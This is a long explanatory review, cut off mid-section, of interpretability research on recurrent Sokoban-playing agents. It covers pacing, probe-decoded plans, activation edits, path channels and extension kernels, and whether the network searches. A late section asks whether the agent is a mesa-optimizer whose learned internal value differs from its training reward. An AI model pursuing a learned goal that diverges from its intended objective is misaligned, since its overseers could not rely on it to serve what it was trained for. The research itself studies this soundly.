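Taufeeque and colleagues found a clear instance on a level they designed. It has one box next to a target, and the agent can reach the box by two equally good paths. The agent takes three steps to the right, returns to the start and then goes left. When the team edited the network's activations on the first step to favour one path, the agent took that path without the detour. The agent had turned back because it failed to commit to a path, and it gained nothing from the detour on such an easy level.

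Most of the results above fit false starts about as well as they fit deliberate pacing. False starts would be common early in a level and when the plan is poor. Thinking steps would remove them because the plan would change before the agent moved. The agent would then continue exactly as it does after the loop. The exception is the experiment with a smaller penalty for no-ops, since an agent that only corrects its mistakes has no obvious reason to start taking no-ops when the penalty shrinks.

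Recurrent agents work on their plans while they move. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained Sokoban agents that make only one pass through their layers at each step and carry their internal state to the next. They compared a four-layer network with a two-layer one, using probes to measure how many of the agent's future moves they could read from its activations. The four-layer network started with a more complete plan, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few steps, and the two performed almost identically.

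Ordinary moves therefore also give the agent time to think. If an agent has a long walk to its first box, it can improve its plan on the way without taking extra steps, and it needs a loop only if the next useful move is a risky push. But an agent that habitually moves while its plan is incomplete will sometimes walk the wrong way, which can also produce a loop. Anokhin and colleagues' result makes both kinds of loop plausible.

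The team accepts that some cycles are accidents. Thinking steps at the start removed about 60% of early cycles in DRC(1,1) and 75% in DRC(3,3). The team takes this to mean that DRC(1,1), the weaker network, makes more accidental cycles. By the same reasoning, some of the remaining 25% in DRC(3,3) are probably accidental too.

They also trained a probe to predict from the whole board's activations whether the agent was currently in a cycle. It reached an F1 of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always predicting a cycle. They concluded that the network does not represent whether it is in a cycle. The agent could still pace for a good reason without representing that it is pacing, just as it could learn any other useful habit, but the result does not support the idea of an internal decision to wait.

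However, the probe may have had little chance of doing well. Its training data left out the first five steps of every level, because the plan is still forming then. Most cycles begin in those steps, so the probe learned mainly from less typical ones. Cycles were also rare in the test data, making up only about 7% of the time steps, as implied by the 12.8% score of a rule that always answers "yes".

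The agent's planned route at the first step of a loop could help separate the two explanations. The team already had a probe that predicts, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next leave it. If the agent plans a two-step loop, the probe's predictions for two neighbouring squares should point at each other. If the loop is a false start, the predictions should lead somewhere else at first and change after the agent has set off.

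### Why reward could select pacing without lookahead

The team's 2025 paper describes most loops as a learned way of gaining time and says the policy "seeks test-time compute when needed". Even if this is right, it doesn't show that the agent uses the time to predict consequences, because training rewards a delay based on what happens afterwards, regardless of how the delay helps.

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, work this out in a simple mathematical model. In addition to the state of the environment *s*, the agent has a thought state τ, which affects what it does but not what happens in the world. A thought action changes τ to τ′, earns no reward and leaves *s* alone. If the agent currently acts without thinking, one round of policy improvement makes it think first only if

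γ v(s, τ′) > q(s, τ, a) for every ordinary action a

Here γ is the discount, v(s, τ′) is the reward the agent can expect once its thought state has changed, and q(s, τ, a) is the reward it can expect if it takes action *a* now. The agent learns to think when its existing policy earns enough extra reward in the new thought state to make up for the delay. The condition does not require the agent to predict or search.

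The example is a corridor of ten squares with a goal at one end and an agent with two possible thought states. The initial policy always walks away from the goal in the first state and towards it in the second. After one round of improvement, the agent learns to switch to the second state and then walk to the goal. It has a bad policy, a good policy and a way to switch between them, but no model of its environment.

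A recurrent network with a poor starting state could fit the same description. If the network plays better from the state it settles into after a few updates than from the one in which it begins a level, training could reinforce any harmless movement that delays the first push. Pacing would then be purposeful in that it earns reward by gaining time, but the network would use that time only to settle.

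During training in the corridor example, the agent first stops thinking on squares close to the goal and then everywhere. This resembles the Sokoban agent's results, where the gain from thinking time faded on medium levels while it kept growing on hard ones. Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal policy never takes thought actions, since it could always do immediately whatever it would have done after thinking. But their proof assumes that the agent can learn the right action for every state directly. A network with a fixed number of layers per step may be unable to compute the right push that quickly on a difficult board, so some delay could remain worthwhile however long training lasts. Their model also assumes that rewards are never negative, whereas each step in Sokoban gives a reward of -0.1.

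The agent's plan is noticeably worse than usual when it begins to pace, so its need for time depends on the board. This counts against a simple warm-up, in which the network only has to leave its starting state. That state is the same on every level, so a loop would help the network's computation about as much on one level as on another, though the benefit would be larger where early mistakes do more harm. But a network without any lookahead could also take longer to settle on a complicated board than on a simple one.

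## Whether the agent's stored plan improves during the extra steps

Solve rates and walking patterns don't show what a network computes while it waits. To study this, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict a DRC(3,3) agent's future moves from its activations. They tracked how the predictions changed as the agent waited, then edited the activations to test whether its behavior changed accordingly.

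This agent, which sees the board as symbols instead of pixels, trained for 250 million steps on unfiltered levels and solves 97.3% of unseen ones. After training, it always takes its most probable action, and it still solves more medium and hard levels with up to five thinking steps. The gain therefore cannot come from choosing moves less randomly, which leaves settling and the slow spread of information as the main alternatives to planning.

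### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues gave each square of the board two labels:

- **Agent approach direction** records the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- **Box push direction** records the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each label is up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after an episode ended.

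Here are the correct box push directions for the corridor level described earlier, assuming the agent finds the 17-move solution. An arrow shows which way a box will leave that square, and no box will leave a square without an arrow.

```
At the start      After the first push
#########         #########
#   #####         #   #####
#  v#####         #  v#####
#  ^  > #         #  >  > #
#   #####         #   #####
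#########         #########
```

If an agent were about to make the fatal mistake, the map would have an arrow pointing right on the first box's square at the start. Anyone who can read this map from the network can predict the mistake before the agent moves.

The map doesn't show the full sequence of actions. Each square shows only its next push, so the first box's final push to the right is missing until the box has moved up. The map also omits the order in which the agent will deal with the boxes, a limitation Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge in their own version.

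Bush and colleagues also checked whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves. They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps later. These probes did only slightly better than probes that saw just the board. The network seems to store its plan as routes on the board. If it also has a list of moves, a linear probe cannot read it.

### How the probes read the map

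A probe computes a score for each label k from the activations g at one square:

l_k = w_k · g

Each probe predicts the label with the highest score. The 1×1 probes use only the 32 numbers that one layer's memory holds at the square being labelled, so they have 32 × 5 = 160 weights. They are kept small because a larger probe might learn to solve part of the puzzle itself. The 3×3 probes also use the numbers at the eight surrounding squares.

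Most squares have the label "never", which makes plain accuracy misleading. If 90% of squares have it, a probe that always predicts "never" is right 90% of the time but useless. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five labels. That probe scores about 0.95 on "never" and zero on the other four, for a macro F1 of 0.19.

As a baseline, they trained probes of the same kind on the raw observation. Averaging the scores they report for the five labels gives these values of macro F1:

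| Label and probe | Raw board | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction, 1×1 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Box push direction, 1×1 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Agent approach direction, 3×3 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Box push direction, 3×3 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The 1×1 baseline receives only whether its square holds a wall, a box or something else, so it can hardly do well. The network's activations at the same square predict the future much better, which means the network has moved information there from elsewhere on the board. Widening the probe helps the baseline far more than it helps the probes on the network, so most of the network's information about a square is stored at that square's position.

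The baseline does not rule out every simple explanation. Boxes tend to travel along short routes to nearby targets, so probes could also make fairly good predictions from a network that only marked such routes. Probing an untrained network of the same design would be a useful further control, because it would show how much of the probes' accuracy comes from mixing information between squares without any learning.

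### The map during a pause

In the main test, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 episodes. They read the map at each of the resulting 15 ticks and compared each reading with what the agent did afterwards. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both labels and in all three layers.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same in their own DRC(3,3). They also measured the plan's length by following unbroken chains of predicted pushes outward from the boxes. The chains grew longer and more accurate during thinking steps, as they do while the agent paces. The plan reaches far ahead, since their probe predicts at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happen. That figure appears to count only moves that did occur, so it doesn't measure false alarms. The probe's overall F1 of 86% is a fairer summary because it penalizes false alarms.

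Rising F1 means the map increasingly matches what the agent will do, but the plan itself may not be improving, because an agent that settles firmly on a bad route would also score well. Some of the rise may also come from the probes. Taufeeque and colleagues left the first five steps of each episode out of the probes' training data, so the probes may decode the network's early states poorly even if those states already contain a plan.

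A set of corridor levels gives more specific evidence. Bush and colleagues built 80 versions of the trap for each of four corridor lengths: 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. The agent needed zero, one, two and three thinking steps, respectively, to solve at least half the levels of each length. In their examples from the longest corridors, the agent at first plans to push the near box onto the target at the entrance. During the pause, its planned walking route grows backward from the box at the far end. When the route reaches the entrance, the agent changes its first push and moves the near box out of the way.

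The agent needs more thinking steps in longer corridors, which a simple warm-up would not explain. Bush and colleagues take this as evidence of deeper search. But the corridors differ only in length, so the result fits a network that extends one route at a limited speed at least as well as it fits one that compares alternatives. The speed is about four squares per thinking step, less than half of what the convolutions allow, so the limit seems to come from how the network builds routes.

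An agent's plan can improve during a pause without the agent solving many more levels. Bush and colleagues trained two more agents, the one-layer DRC(1,9) and the nine-layer DRC(9,1), for 100 million steps each. Five thinking steps add 45 passes through a layer in either network, and in both the map became more accurate during the pause. But DRC(9,1) solved an extra 5.3% of medium levels, while DRC(1,9) solved only an extra 0.8%, which is hard to distinguish from no gain. DRC(1,9) is also weaker overall, solving 84.9% of unseen levels compared with 94.2% for DRC(9,1), so even its improved plans may often have been too poor to solve a medium level.

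### Editing the map

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the map steers the agent, Bush and colleagues added a probe's own weights to the activations at a chosen square:

g′ = g + w_k

This raises the score for label k at that square. If the agent acts on the map, it should behave as though k were part of its plan.

The researchers designed 25 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 25 in which it can push one box along a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected these to get 200 levels of each type. Without edits, the agent takes the short option. The researchers marked the squares of the short option as "never" at every step, and added an arrow at the start of the long option until the agent had taken it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control,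 they repeated the edits with random probes scaled to a similar size.

| Edited layer | Walking route, trained probes | Walking route, random probes | Box route, trained probes | Box route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes succeed surprisingly often, and their results vary widely. For walking routes at layer 3, the standard deviation across the five random probes is 38 points, so at least one must have worked on most levels. Only two routes are available, so anything that disrupts the short one may send the agent along the other. Consistent with this, when the researchers left out the "never" marks and added only arrows, success fell sharply for walking routes but much less for box routes. The box-route result at layer 3, 80.6% compared with 4.1%, is therefore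 the cleanest evidence that the content of the map matters.

In the examples the researchers show, they added an arrow only at the start of the long route. A few steps later, the rest of the map had also changed, and the probe decoded a plan that followed the whole route.

Another experiment connects the map directly to thinking time. Bush and colleagues built 200 more corridor traps. The agent solves none of them without a pause and most of them with one. The researchers then gave it no pause and instead edited the network to add part of the plan that a pause would normally produce. In one version, they added an arrow showing the agent stepping into the corridor entrance. This edit was highly successful at layer 2. It did not specify what to do with the box beside the entrance, but the agent moved the box out of the way by itself.

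In another version, Bush and colleagues added an arrow showing the agent which way to push that box. This version is less informative because the arrow supplies the correct first push. The arrow worked no better than random probes at layer 2, but much better than the walking arrow at layer 3. They suggest that the network detects conflicts between its walking route and its box routes at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3.

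The walking arrow's success shows that the right piece of plan can replace the extra time. The agent made no additional updates, so its internal state had no extra chance to settle. Together with the tick-by-tick readings, this makes a good case that extra time helps on these levels by changing a plan that steers the agent's actions. The reverse experiment could strengthen the case by giving the agent its pause but holding the map at the corridor entrance fixed. If this explanation is right, the gain should disappear.

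### Why two teams got different success rates

Taufeeque and colleagues edited their own network on hard Boxoban levels and got much lower figures. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest change that raises a label's score to a chosen value α. For activations h and probe weights p, this is

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − p · h)

The researchers also set the scores of the other labels to zero, then counted how often the agent's action changed as intended. Edits to box directions worked in 49.3% of cases, and edits to agent directions in only 7.1%.

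They also report a "best case", which tries all three alternative directions and counts a success if any of them works without leaving a box obviously stuck. The best-case success rate is 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. They introduced this measure because the network seemed to resist edits that would ruin a level. But three attempts would raise the success rate even without such resistance. If each attempt worked independently at the average rate, at least one would succeed 87% of the time for boxes and 20% for the agent. These rates are close to the reported ones, so the best-case results are little evidence that the network resists harmful edits in particular.

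The two teams' percentages measure different things. Bush and colleagues chose levels where the alternative also leads to a solution, edited the whole short route, and checked whether the agent finished the level in the desired way. Taufeeque and colleagues took positions from hard levels, where many alternatives are poor, and edited only the square that the box or agent currently occupied. The rest of the map still contained the old plan, so the agent could return to it. When the team steered a box for four steps in a nearly empty level and then stopped, the agent switched to a simpler route.

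The gap for agent directions is probably also large because, on a hard level, the box routes largely determine where the agent has to walk, so an arrow that changes only the walking route conflicts with them. There was no such conflict in the walking-route levels of Bush and colleagues, where both paths lead to the same boxes, or in the two-path level where Taufeeque and colleagues stopped the agent's false start by editing only the walking route. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network follows its box plan first and uses agent directions as a secondary guide.

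### Plan quality across training

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the map and the thinking-time gain appear together during training. They saved the network every million steps for the first 50 million and trained new probes for each saved copy, since the correct labels change as the agent's behavior changes. Across the copies, the probes' macro F1 was strongly correlated with the number of extra levels, out of 1,000 medium ones, that the agent solved after five thinking steps.

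This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because almost everything about an agent improves early in training, so any two measures of skill tend to rise together. At first the agent wanders, which makes its future moves hard to predict, and it cannot use extra thinking time to find a solution. Both measures would therefore start low and rise later even if the map did not contribute to the gain. The 50 copies also come from one training run, so they are far from 50 independent observations.

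Another problem is that the count of extra levels leaves out levels that the pause makes the agent fail. In the appendix, Bush and colleagues describe extra levels as those the agent fails by default but solves after thinking. In the FAR.AI agent, new failures were about a third as common as new solutions. A pause that merely changed the agent's choices would still produce some extra levels.

In a second, more direct comparison, the researchers measured how much each saved copy's F1 rose between the first and fifteenth tick of the pause. Copies whose plans improved more also tended to solve more extra levels. General skill could still produce this pattern, because a network that cannot form a plan cannot improve one. Comparing copies that solve the same share of levels without a pause, taken from several training runs, would largely remove this problem.

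Later training would be a harder test of the link between the accuracy of the agent's map and its gain from extra thinking time. In the FAR.AI run, the gain on medium levels peaked early and then faded while the agent kept improving. If the map's accuracy kept rising during that period, the correlation seen in the first 50 million steps would have reversed.

### Whether the network evaluates its plans

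Bush and colleagues compare their definition of planning with those used in classical AI, neuroscience and reinforcement learning. All these definitions require the agent to choose actions based on their predicted outcomes. A map that forms during a pause and steers the agent shows that the agent forms plans and acts on them. There is much less evidence that the agent also evaluates its plans, and it consists mainly of examples from levels that Bush and colleagues designed.

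In some of these, the map first shows a box going through a corridor where the agent could never get behind it to push, and later shows it taking another route. In others, it first shows two boxes going to the same target, and later shows one going elsewhere. The researchers also changed levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the map changed to show a way around it in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the map changed to show that route in only three of five.

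Simpler rules could produce at least some of these changes, even though they resemble what a system that checks its plans would do. A network that erased any route running into an obstacle would react to a new wall without estimating how good the old and new routes were. It might also ignore a new shortcut as long as its existing route still worked, as happened in the other two examples. A system that regularly compared complete routes should have found the shortcut.

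Taufeeque and colleagues looked directly for signs that the network compares competing routes. Their probes could read its estimate of future reward from a whole layer almost perfectly, but the researchers found no separate estimates for competing routes. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not search among competing plans. It may still evaluate routes in a form that the probes missed.

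It is also unclear how far the map itself counts as a prediction of consequences. Bush and colleagues argue that it does, because box push directions describe what the agent's actions will do to the boxes. But a box always moves in the same direction as the agent that pushes it, so an arrow could simply record an intended push. Finding out whether the network also stores what a push does to the board requires examining the weights that extend a route from one square to the next, as Taufeeque and colleagues later did.

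## Whether the Sokoban network contains a model of the game

Probes can show that a network stores routes for the boxes, but not how it builds them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues studied the weights of the same DRC(3,3) agent that paces. They found that the weights that lengthen a route encode where a push moves a box. They describe this as part of a learned transition model, a model of how each action changes the state of the game. They worked out only part of the network and can't yet explain, for instance, what determines when it switches from one box to another.

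### Where the network keeps its routes

Many of the network's 96 channels (32 in each of its three layers) have a simple meaning. If a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the agent will push a box right when one is there. The team calls these path channels. They found 20 that each represent box pushes in one direction, 18 that each represent the player's steps in one direction, and others that mix several directions.

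Short-term path channels store moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term ones store moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network can therefore store two different pushes for the same square. In the corridor level, for example, it can store both the first box's upward push and its much later push to the right. Once the agent has made the earlier push, the later one moves from a long-term channel into a short-term one.

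The network relies surprisingly little on its layers' memory, c. When the researchers replaced c with its average value at the start of every time step, the solve rate fell by 21%. When they did the same to the layers' output, h, the network solved no levels. The plan persists mainly because the network feeds h back through its convolutions at every tick, which rewrites the routes. The convolution weights therefore control how a route changes while the agent waits.

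### How a route grows

Here is a small level with one box, made up for illustration.

```
########
#    ###
#@$    #
#### ###
#### ###
#### ###
####.###
########
```

The player has to push the box two squares to the right, move above it, and push it down four squares. The upper corridor continues to the right past the turning, and a box pushed into that dead end can't be pushed back out.

The diagrams below show in simplified form how the network would find the route. An arrow marks a square where a path channel is active.

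```
Start       Dead end    After pruning
########    ########    ########
#    ###    #    ###    #    ###
# >    #    # >>>>>#    # >>v  #
#### ###    ####v###    ####v###
#### ###    ####v###    ####v###
####v###    ####v###    ####v###
####.###    ####.###    ####.###
########    ########    ########
```

The encoder's weights start the routes by activating path channels near boxes and targets. These activations appear ahead of a box in the direction of the push and on the side of a target from which a box would arrive. In this level, an arrow pointing right appears at the box and one pointing down appears above the target.

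Extension kernels then lengthen both pieces by one square per application, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. A kernel is the small grid of weights that a convolutional layer applies at every position. Some extension kernels continue a route straight, and others let it turn by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. The straight kernels have larger weights, so a route keeps going straight until something stops it. Here the arrows from the box run past the turning and into the dead end.

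Walls stop a route because the network puts negative values on them. The extension kernels spread negative values along the route as well as positive ones, so the arrows in a dead end fade one by one, from the wall back to where the route entered it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking.

At the turning, the network has to choose between pushing right and pushing down. Short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, and the strongest suppresses the rest, which the team calls a winner-takes-all mechanism. While the route into the dead end is strong, it keeps the downward arrow from appearing at the turning. When that route fades, the downward arrow replaces it and the two pieces join.

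Without the gates and other complications, the whole update has roughly this form, where p_d(x) is the activity at square x of the channel for pushes in direction d:

new p_d(x) = p_d(x) + a [p_d(x − e_d) + p_d(x + e_d)] + b [p_k(x − e_k) + p_k(x + e_d)] − c p_k(x) − w(x)

Here e_d is one step in direction d, and k is a direction at right angles to d. The network adds up the terms for the two such directions. The weight a extends routes in a straight line, the smaller weight b lets them turn, and c sets the strength of the competition. In each square bracket, the first term extends a route forwards and the second extends it backwards. The last term, w(x), is large at walls and zero on open floor.

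The network turns a box route into moves by copying it into the player's channels, shifted by one square because the player has to stand behind the box. It then extends the copied route to connect the player to the box, and other channels select the move at the player's current square. After the agent moves, the new image shows the player, and perhaps a box, in a new place, and the encoder deletes the arrow for the move just made.

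### Tests of this account

To test whether the network relies on what its weights suggest, the team erased the information that different groups of channels had carried over from earlier time steps and measured how much the solve rate on medium levels fell.

| Channels cleared | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

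The random group matters because 59 channels would probably hold more useful information than 37, regardless of their function. Even with equal numbers, clearing path channels lowered the solve rate about four times as much. These falls are relative to the original solve rate, so a network with no stored routes could still solve about 42% as many levels as before. On those levels, it can presumably build a good enough route from scratch within a single time step.

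Editing the box-movement channels redirected the agent in 86% of cases. The same team's earlier probe-based edits to box directions had worked in 49.3%. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that editing individual channels changes the plan more reliably than editing along the directions a probe learns.

To test backtracking, the researchers used a 20×20 level in which the route at first runs into a wall. When they forced the negative values at the wall to be positive, the network drew its route straight through the wall. They then tried the same kind of edit on moments from 512 levels when an arrow had faded sharply next to a negative value. Making that value positive kept the arrow from fading in 85% of cases for long-term channels, but in only 49% for short-term ones. They explain the lower figure by saying that negative values in the short-term channels also come from competition between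 directions and from rules for avoiding stuck boxes. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by separating out those cases.

To test how routes compete, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes for a box. Normally one route suppresses the other within two time steps. When they removed the weights connecting the "box down" and "box right" channels, both routes stayed active.

The team also trained four more networks from different random starting weights. All four developed long-term and short-term path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the winner-takes-all pattern. This architecture therefore probably usually learns the mechanism from Sokoban, though a different architecture might learn something else. In the original run, the winner-takes-all pattern was in place after 19 million training steps, and most of the thinking-time gain had appeared by 70 million.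 We would expect this order if the gain depends on the mechanism, but much else about the agent was also improving then.

### Whether the network consults a model

The main reason to say that the network contains a model of the game is that its kernels encode two of the game's rules. In the formula above, the shift by e_d encodes the rule that a push moves a box one square in the direction of the push, and the wall term encodes the rule that a box can't enter a wall. While choosing a move, the network applies both rules to squares that no box has reached yet, then applies them again to the result. A route of six pushes therefore contains six linked predictions of where the box will be. A learned reaction such as "push right when a target is to the right" can't be chained in this way, because it produces a move but no new position from which to continue.

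This fits the broad textbook definition of a model, and the wall experiment also supports this conclusion. When the researchers corrupted the information that a wall was impassable, the network produced the route that would make sense if boxes could pass through the wall.

The network learned in training which way to extend a path and where to turn, though its architecture made such rules easy to learn. A 3×3 kernel can do little except move activity to a neighboring square, so the one-square shift may reflect the architecture more than what the network learned. But the kernel could have moved activity in any of eight directions, or in all of them at once, and training produced kernels that extend the "box right" channel along a horizontal line and place turns on the correct square.

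There is a better argument that the network does not contain a model of the game. MuZero has a separate learned model that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Taufeeque and colleagues found nothing like that in the DRC. They describe no stage at which the network represents the whole board as it would be after a push, and the kernels work only as part of drawing a route. The same weights determine where a box goes, how strongly the network favors straight routes and how far a route can reach. When the agent moves, the network gets the result from the next image.

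The knowledge in the kernels is also incomplete, because they describe how one box moves along a route but not how boxes can get in each other's way. In their earlier paper on the agent, Taufeeque and colleagues show a level in which it keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. A full simulation of the board would show that the second box can't go there. In the abstract of their later paper, they rightly claim only part of a transition model, although their conference slides use the broader heading "Transition (world) model".

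These objections show that the model is partial and built into the planning procedure, but not that it is missing. The network doesn't query a separate simulator, but the agent's choice does depend on learned predictions of what its pushes will do, at least for the paths of individual boxes. Counting this as "consulting a model" seems more useful here than requiring a separate simulator, because it distinguishes this agent from one that only reacts to patterns on the board.

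Researchers could test how separable this knowledge is by changing the rules so that every push moves a box two squares. If they could adapt the agent by changing only the extension kernels, it would be reasonable to treat those kernels as the agent's model of pushing. If they had to retrain the whole network, the distinction between the model and the rest of the policy would mostly be the observer's interpretation.

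Each extra thinking step applies the extension kernels again. On levels where the agent needs a longer or better route, the extra time therefore helps through learned knowledge of the game. But the researchers could establish this only by examining the weights. A direct test would weaken the extension kernels slightly, so that the agent still plays reasonably well, and check whether its gain from a pause shrinks more than its ordinary performance does.

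### The dispute over search

Bush and colleagues describe the planning in their own DRC(3,3) as parallel bidirectional search, in which the agent extends several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and evaluates and revises them as it goes. They based this description on examples of plans decoded with probes. The extension kernels directly support the parallel and bidirectional parts of the description. They also help explain one of Bush and colleagues' odder examples, in which the network kept planning on a board with no player. Box routes start from boxes and targets, so the network can begin them without knowing where the player is.

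It is harder to establish that the network evaluates plans. In an earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues counted a process as search only if it picks the plan with the highest predicted value, and their probes found no separate values for competing routes.

The probes that recovered the network's overall estimate of future reward worked almost as well when they were given only each channel's average over the board. Probes restricted to one square did worse, accounting for 41% to 79% of the variation, depending on the layer. The researchers suspect that the successful probes were just counting the squares the agent still had to cross. Such a count gives a single value for the whole plan and doesn't evaluate the alternatives.

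The study of the weights then revealed competition between routes, which the probes had missed. On the level with two equally good routes, both were active at first and the slightly stronger one won. So the network can hold competing routes at once, at least briefly, and has a way to choose between them. Taufeeque and colleagues now treat a route's strength as something like its value, since it rises when the route connects to a target and falls when the route runs into a wall. Their slides, more loosely, list "sort of a value function" among the parts they identified.

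This value leaves out the agent's penalty of 0.1 per step, which gives the shorter of two successful routes a higher reward. To test whether the network accounts for this, the researchers gave it a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They set its internal state so that each route was missing only two squares, and the network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, it chose the shorter.

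The network evidently picks whichever route reaches the target first. All routes grow at about the same speed, so this is normally the shorter one, even though the network never compares lengths. If two routes arrive together, it picks the one with stronger activity, regardless of length.

Breadth-first search, a standard method for finding a way through a maze, does much the same. It spreads outward one step at a time and stops when it first reaches the goal, so it finds a shortest path without working out how long the others are. Computer scientists call this search. By that standard, the DRC also searches, because it develops several partial routes, drops those that run into obstacles and keeps one that connects.

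Under the stricter definition in the earlier paper, the answer is still probably no. The network compares routes by how strongly they connect, and researchers have so far found nothing in it that compares the reward each route would bring. The two teams mostly agree about what the network does, and much of their disagreement is over what counts as "evaluation". Bush and colleagues count rejecting an unworkable route as evidence of evaluation, while Taufeeque and colleagues at first looked for a separate value attached to each plan.

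### Whether the agent is a mesa-optimizer

In the weights study, Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal by internal optimization. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced this idea in 2019, and it led to the worry that a network's learned goal may differ from its training objective. The slides present the Sokoban network as a "concrete example" for studying the problem.

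The team had already called the network a mesa-optimizer in 2024, in *Pacing Outside the Box*, when its evidence was mainly the network's pacing and its gain from extra thinking time. A commenter noted that Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a system to search internally through a space of possibilities, and asked what evidence there was that the network did this. The gain alone couldn't show that it did, but the later findings about competing routes and backtracking provide much of the evidence the commenter asked for.

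The evidence leaves more doubt about whether the network has a goal. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network's internal value differs harmlessly from its training reward, because route strength leaves out the penalty for each step. This would be a small real example of the mismatch that safety researchers worry about. But the network may instead have a good procedure for connecting boxes to targets, with a preference for short routes built into how fast they grow, and no separate goal.

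Researchers could try to separate these readings by changing the goal inside the network. They could edit the channels that mark targets so that an ordinary floor square is marked as one, then see whether the agent plans routes there and abandons its usual targets. If it did, they would have found something that works as a goal and can change independently of the planning. A better test would give the network two reachable targets and make one worth more. A system that optimizes should then take a longer route to the more valuable target, while a race between routes would still favor the nearer one.

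Until someone runs such tests, "mesa-optimizer" is a fair label if breadth-first search counts as optimization, but too strong if an optimizer has to rank its options by how well they serve its goal.

### Where extra time stops helping

A network can have useful knowledge of the game and still gain nothing from thinking longer. Taufeeque and colleagues found this with zig-zag levels, in which the agent must move boxes from the left side of the board to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. The lanes make the route long but offer few real choices. With the replacement last layers that let it play on larger boards, the network solved every zig-zag level up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16 and above, no matter how many thinking steps it had. On those boards it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the rest of the route.

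The weights explain this failure. The activity that makes up a route gets weaker as the route gets longer, and on a 40×40 level the team saw it fade out after 10 to 15 squares. Training used only 10×10 boards, where routes rarely need to be much longer than that.

More time can't fix this, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each extension passes on 80% of the previous square's activity. After 15 squares, only 3.5% of the original activity is left. Further updates don't strengthen it, because the route has reached a fixed point, an internal state that updates no longer change. The 80% is made up and the real network is less regular, but any steady loss of this kind limits how far the route can extend, however long the network runs.

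Strengthening the network's weights can move this limit. After the researchers multiplied the kernels that update and maintain its internal state by 1.2, with no further training, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25. It also solved a 40×40 version of the level they had used to study backtracking. The unmodified network could solve that level at 20×20 but not at 30×30. In the calculation above, the same factor would raise the share passed on from 80% to 96%, and activity would fall to 3.5% after 82 squares.

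The adjustment is sensitive to the size of the factor. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 level got stuck in a loop, and activity elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. A possible reason, based on the simple calculation, is that 80% × 1.4 is 112%, so activity would grow along a route instead of fading. A wrong route could then become too strong for the negative values at a wall to erase. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, so the loss of activity doesn't come from the extension kernels alone.

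The fading may also help to explain why the gain on ordinary levels stops growing so soon, with success on medium levels peaking at around six thinking steps. On the 20×20 level, routes grew by 7 to 10 squares in the first four time steps. At that rate, six thinking steps would add another 10 to 15 squares, which is about as far as the activity spreads. The figures come from different boards, so the match may be a coincidence.

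Multiplying the kernels by a constant changes their strength but not the directions they encode. The unmodified network therefore already contained the information about pushing needed for a 16×16 zig-zag level. An experimenter who tested it only on such levels would have seen no gain from extra time and might have wrongly concluded that it had no model of the game.

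## Puzzle-solving networks that gain from extra steps without acting

Recurrent networks that solve puzzles are the strongest evidence against treating a gain from extra thinking time as a sign of planning. Such a network receives a complete problem, such as a string of bits or a picture of a maze, updates its internal state repeatedly, and gives an answer. It takes no actions, and the problem does not change while it computes, so it has no environment to predict. Many of these networks still give better answers when they run for longer.

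### Adding two numbers in several passes

The same thing happens in a process simple enough to follow by hand. Take two binary numbers, a and b, and keep replacing both at once:

new a = a XOR b

new b = (a AND b), shifted one place to the left

XOR puts a 1 in every column where exactly one of the numbers has a 1, which adds the columns without carrying. AND puts a 1 where both numbers have one, and the shift moves these carries into the next column. The answer at any moment is the current value of a. For 7 + 1, the process runs like this:

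| Updates | a | b | In decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0111 | 0001 | 7 and 1 |
| 1 | 0110 | 0010 | 6 and 2 |
| 2 | 0100 | 0100 | 4 and 4 |
| 3 | 0000 | 1000 | 0 and 8 |
| 4 | 1000 | 0000 | 8 and 0 |

A fifth update changes nothing, so the process has reached a fixed point. Each of the first four updates makes one more column correct, starting from the right, even though the answer moves further from 8, going from 6 to 4 to 0, before reaching it.

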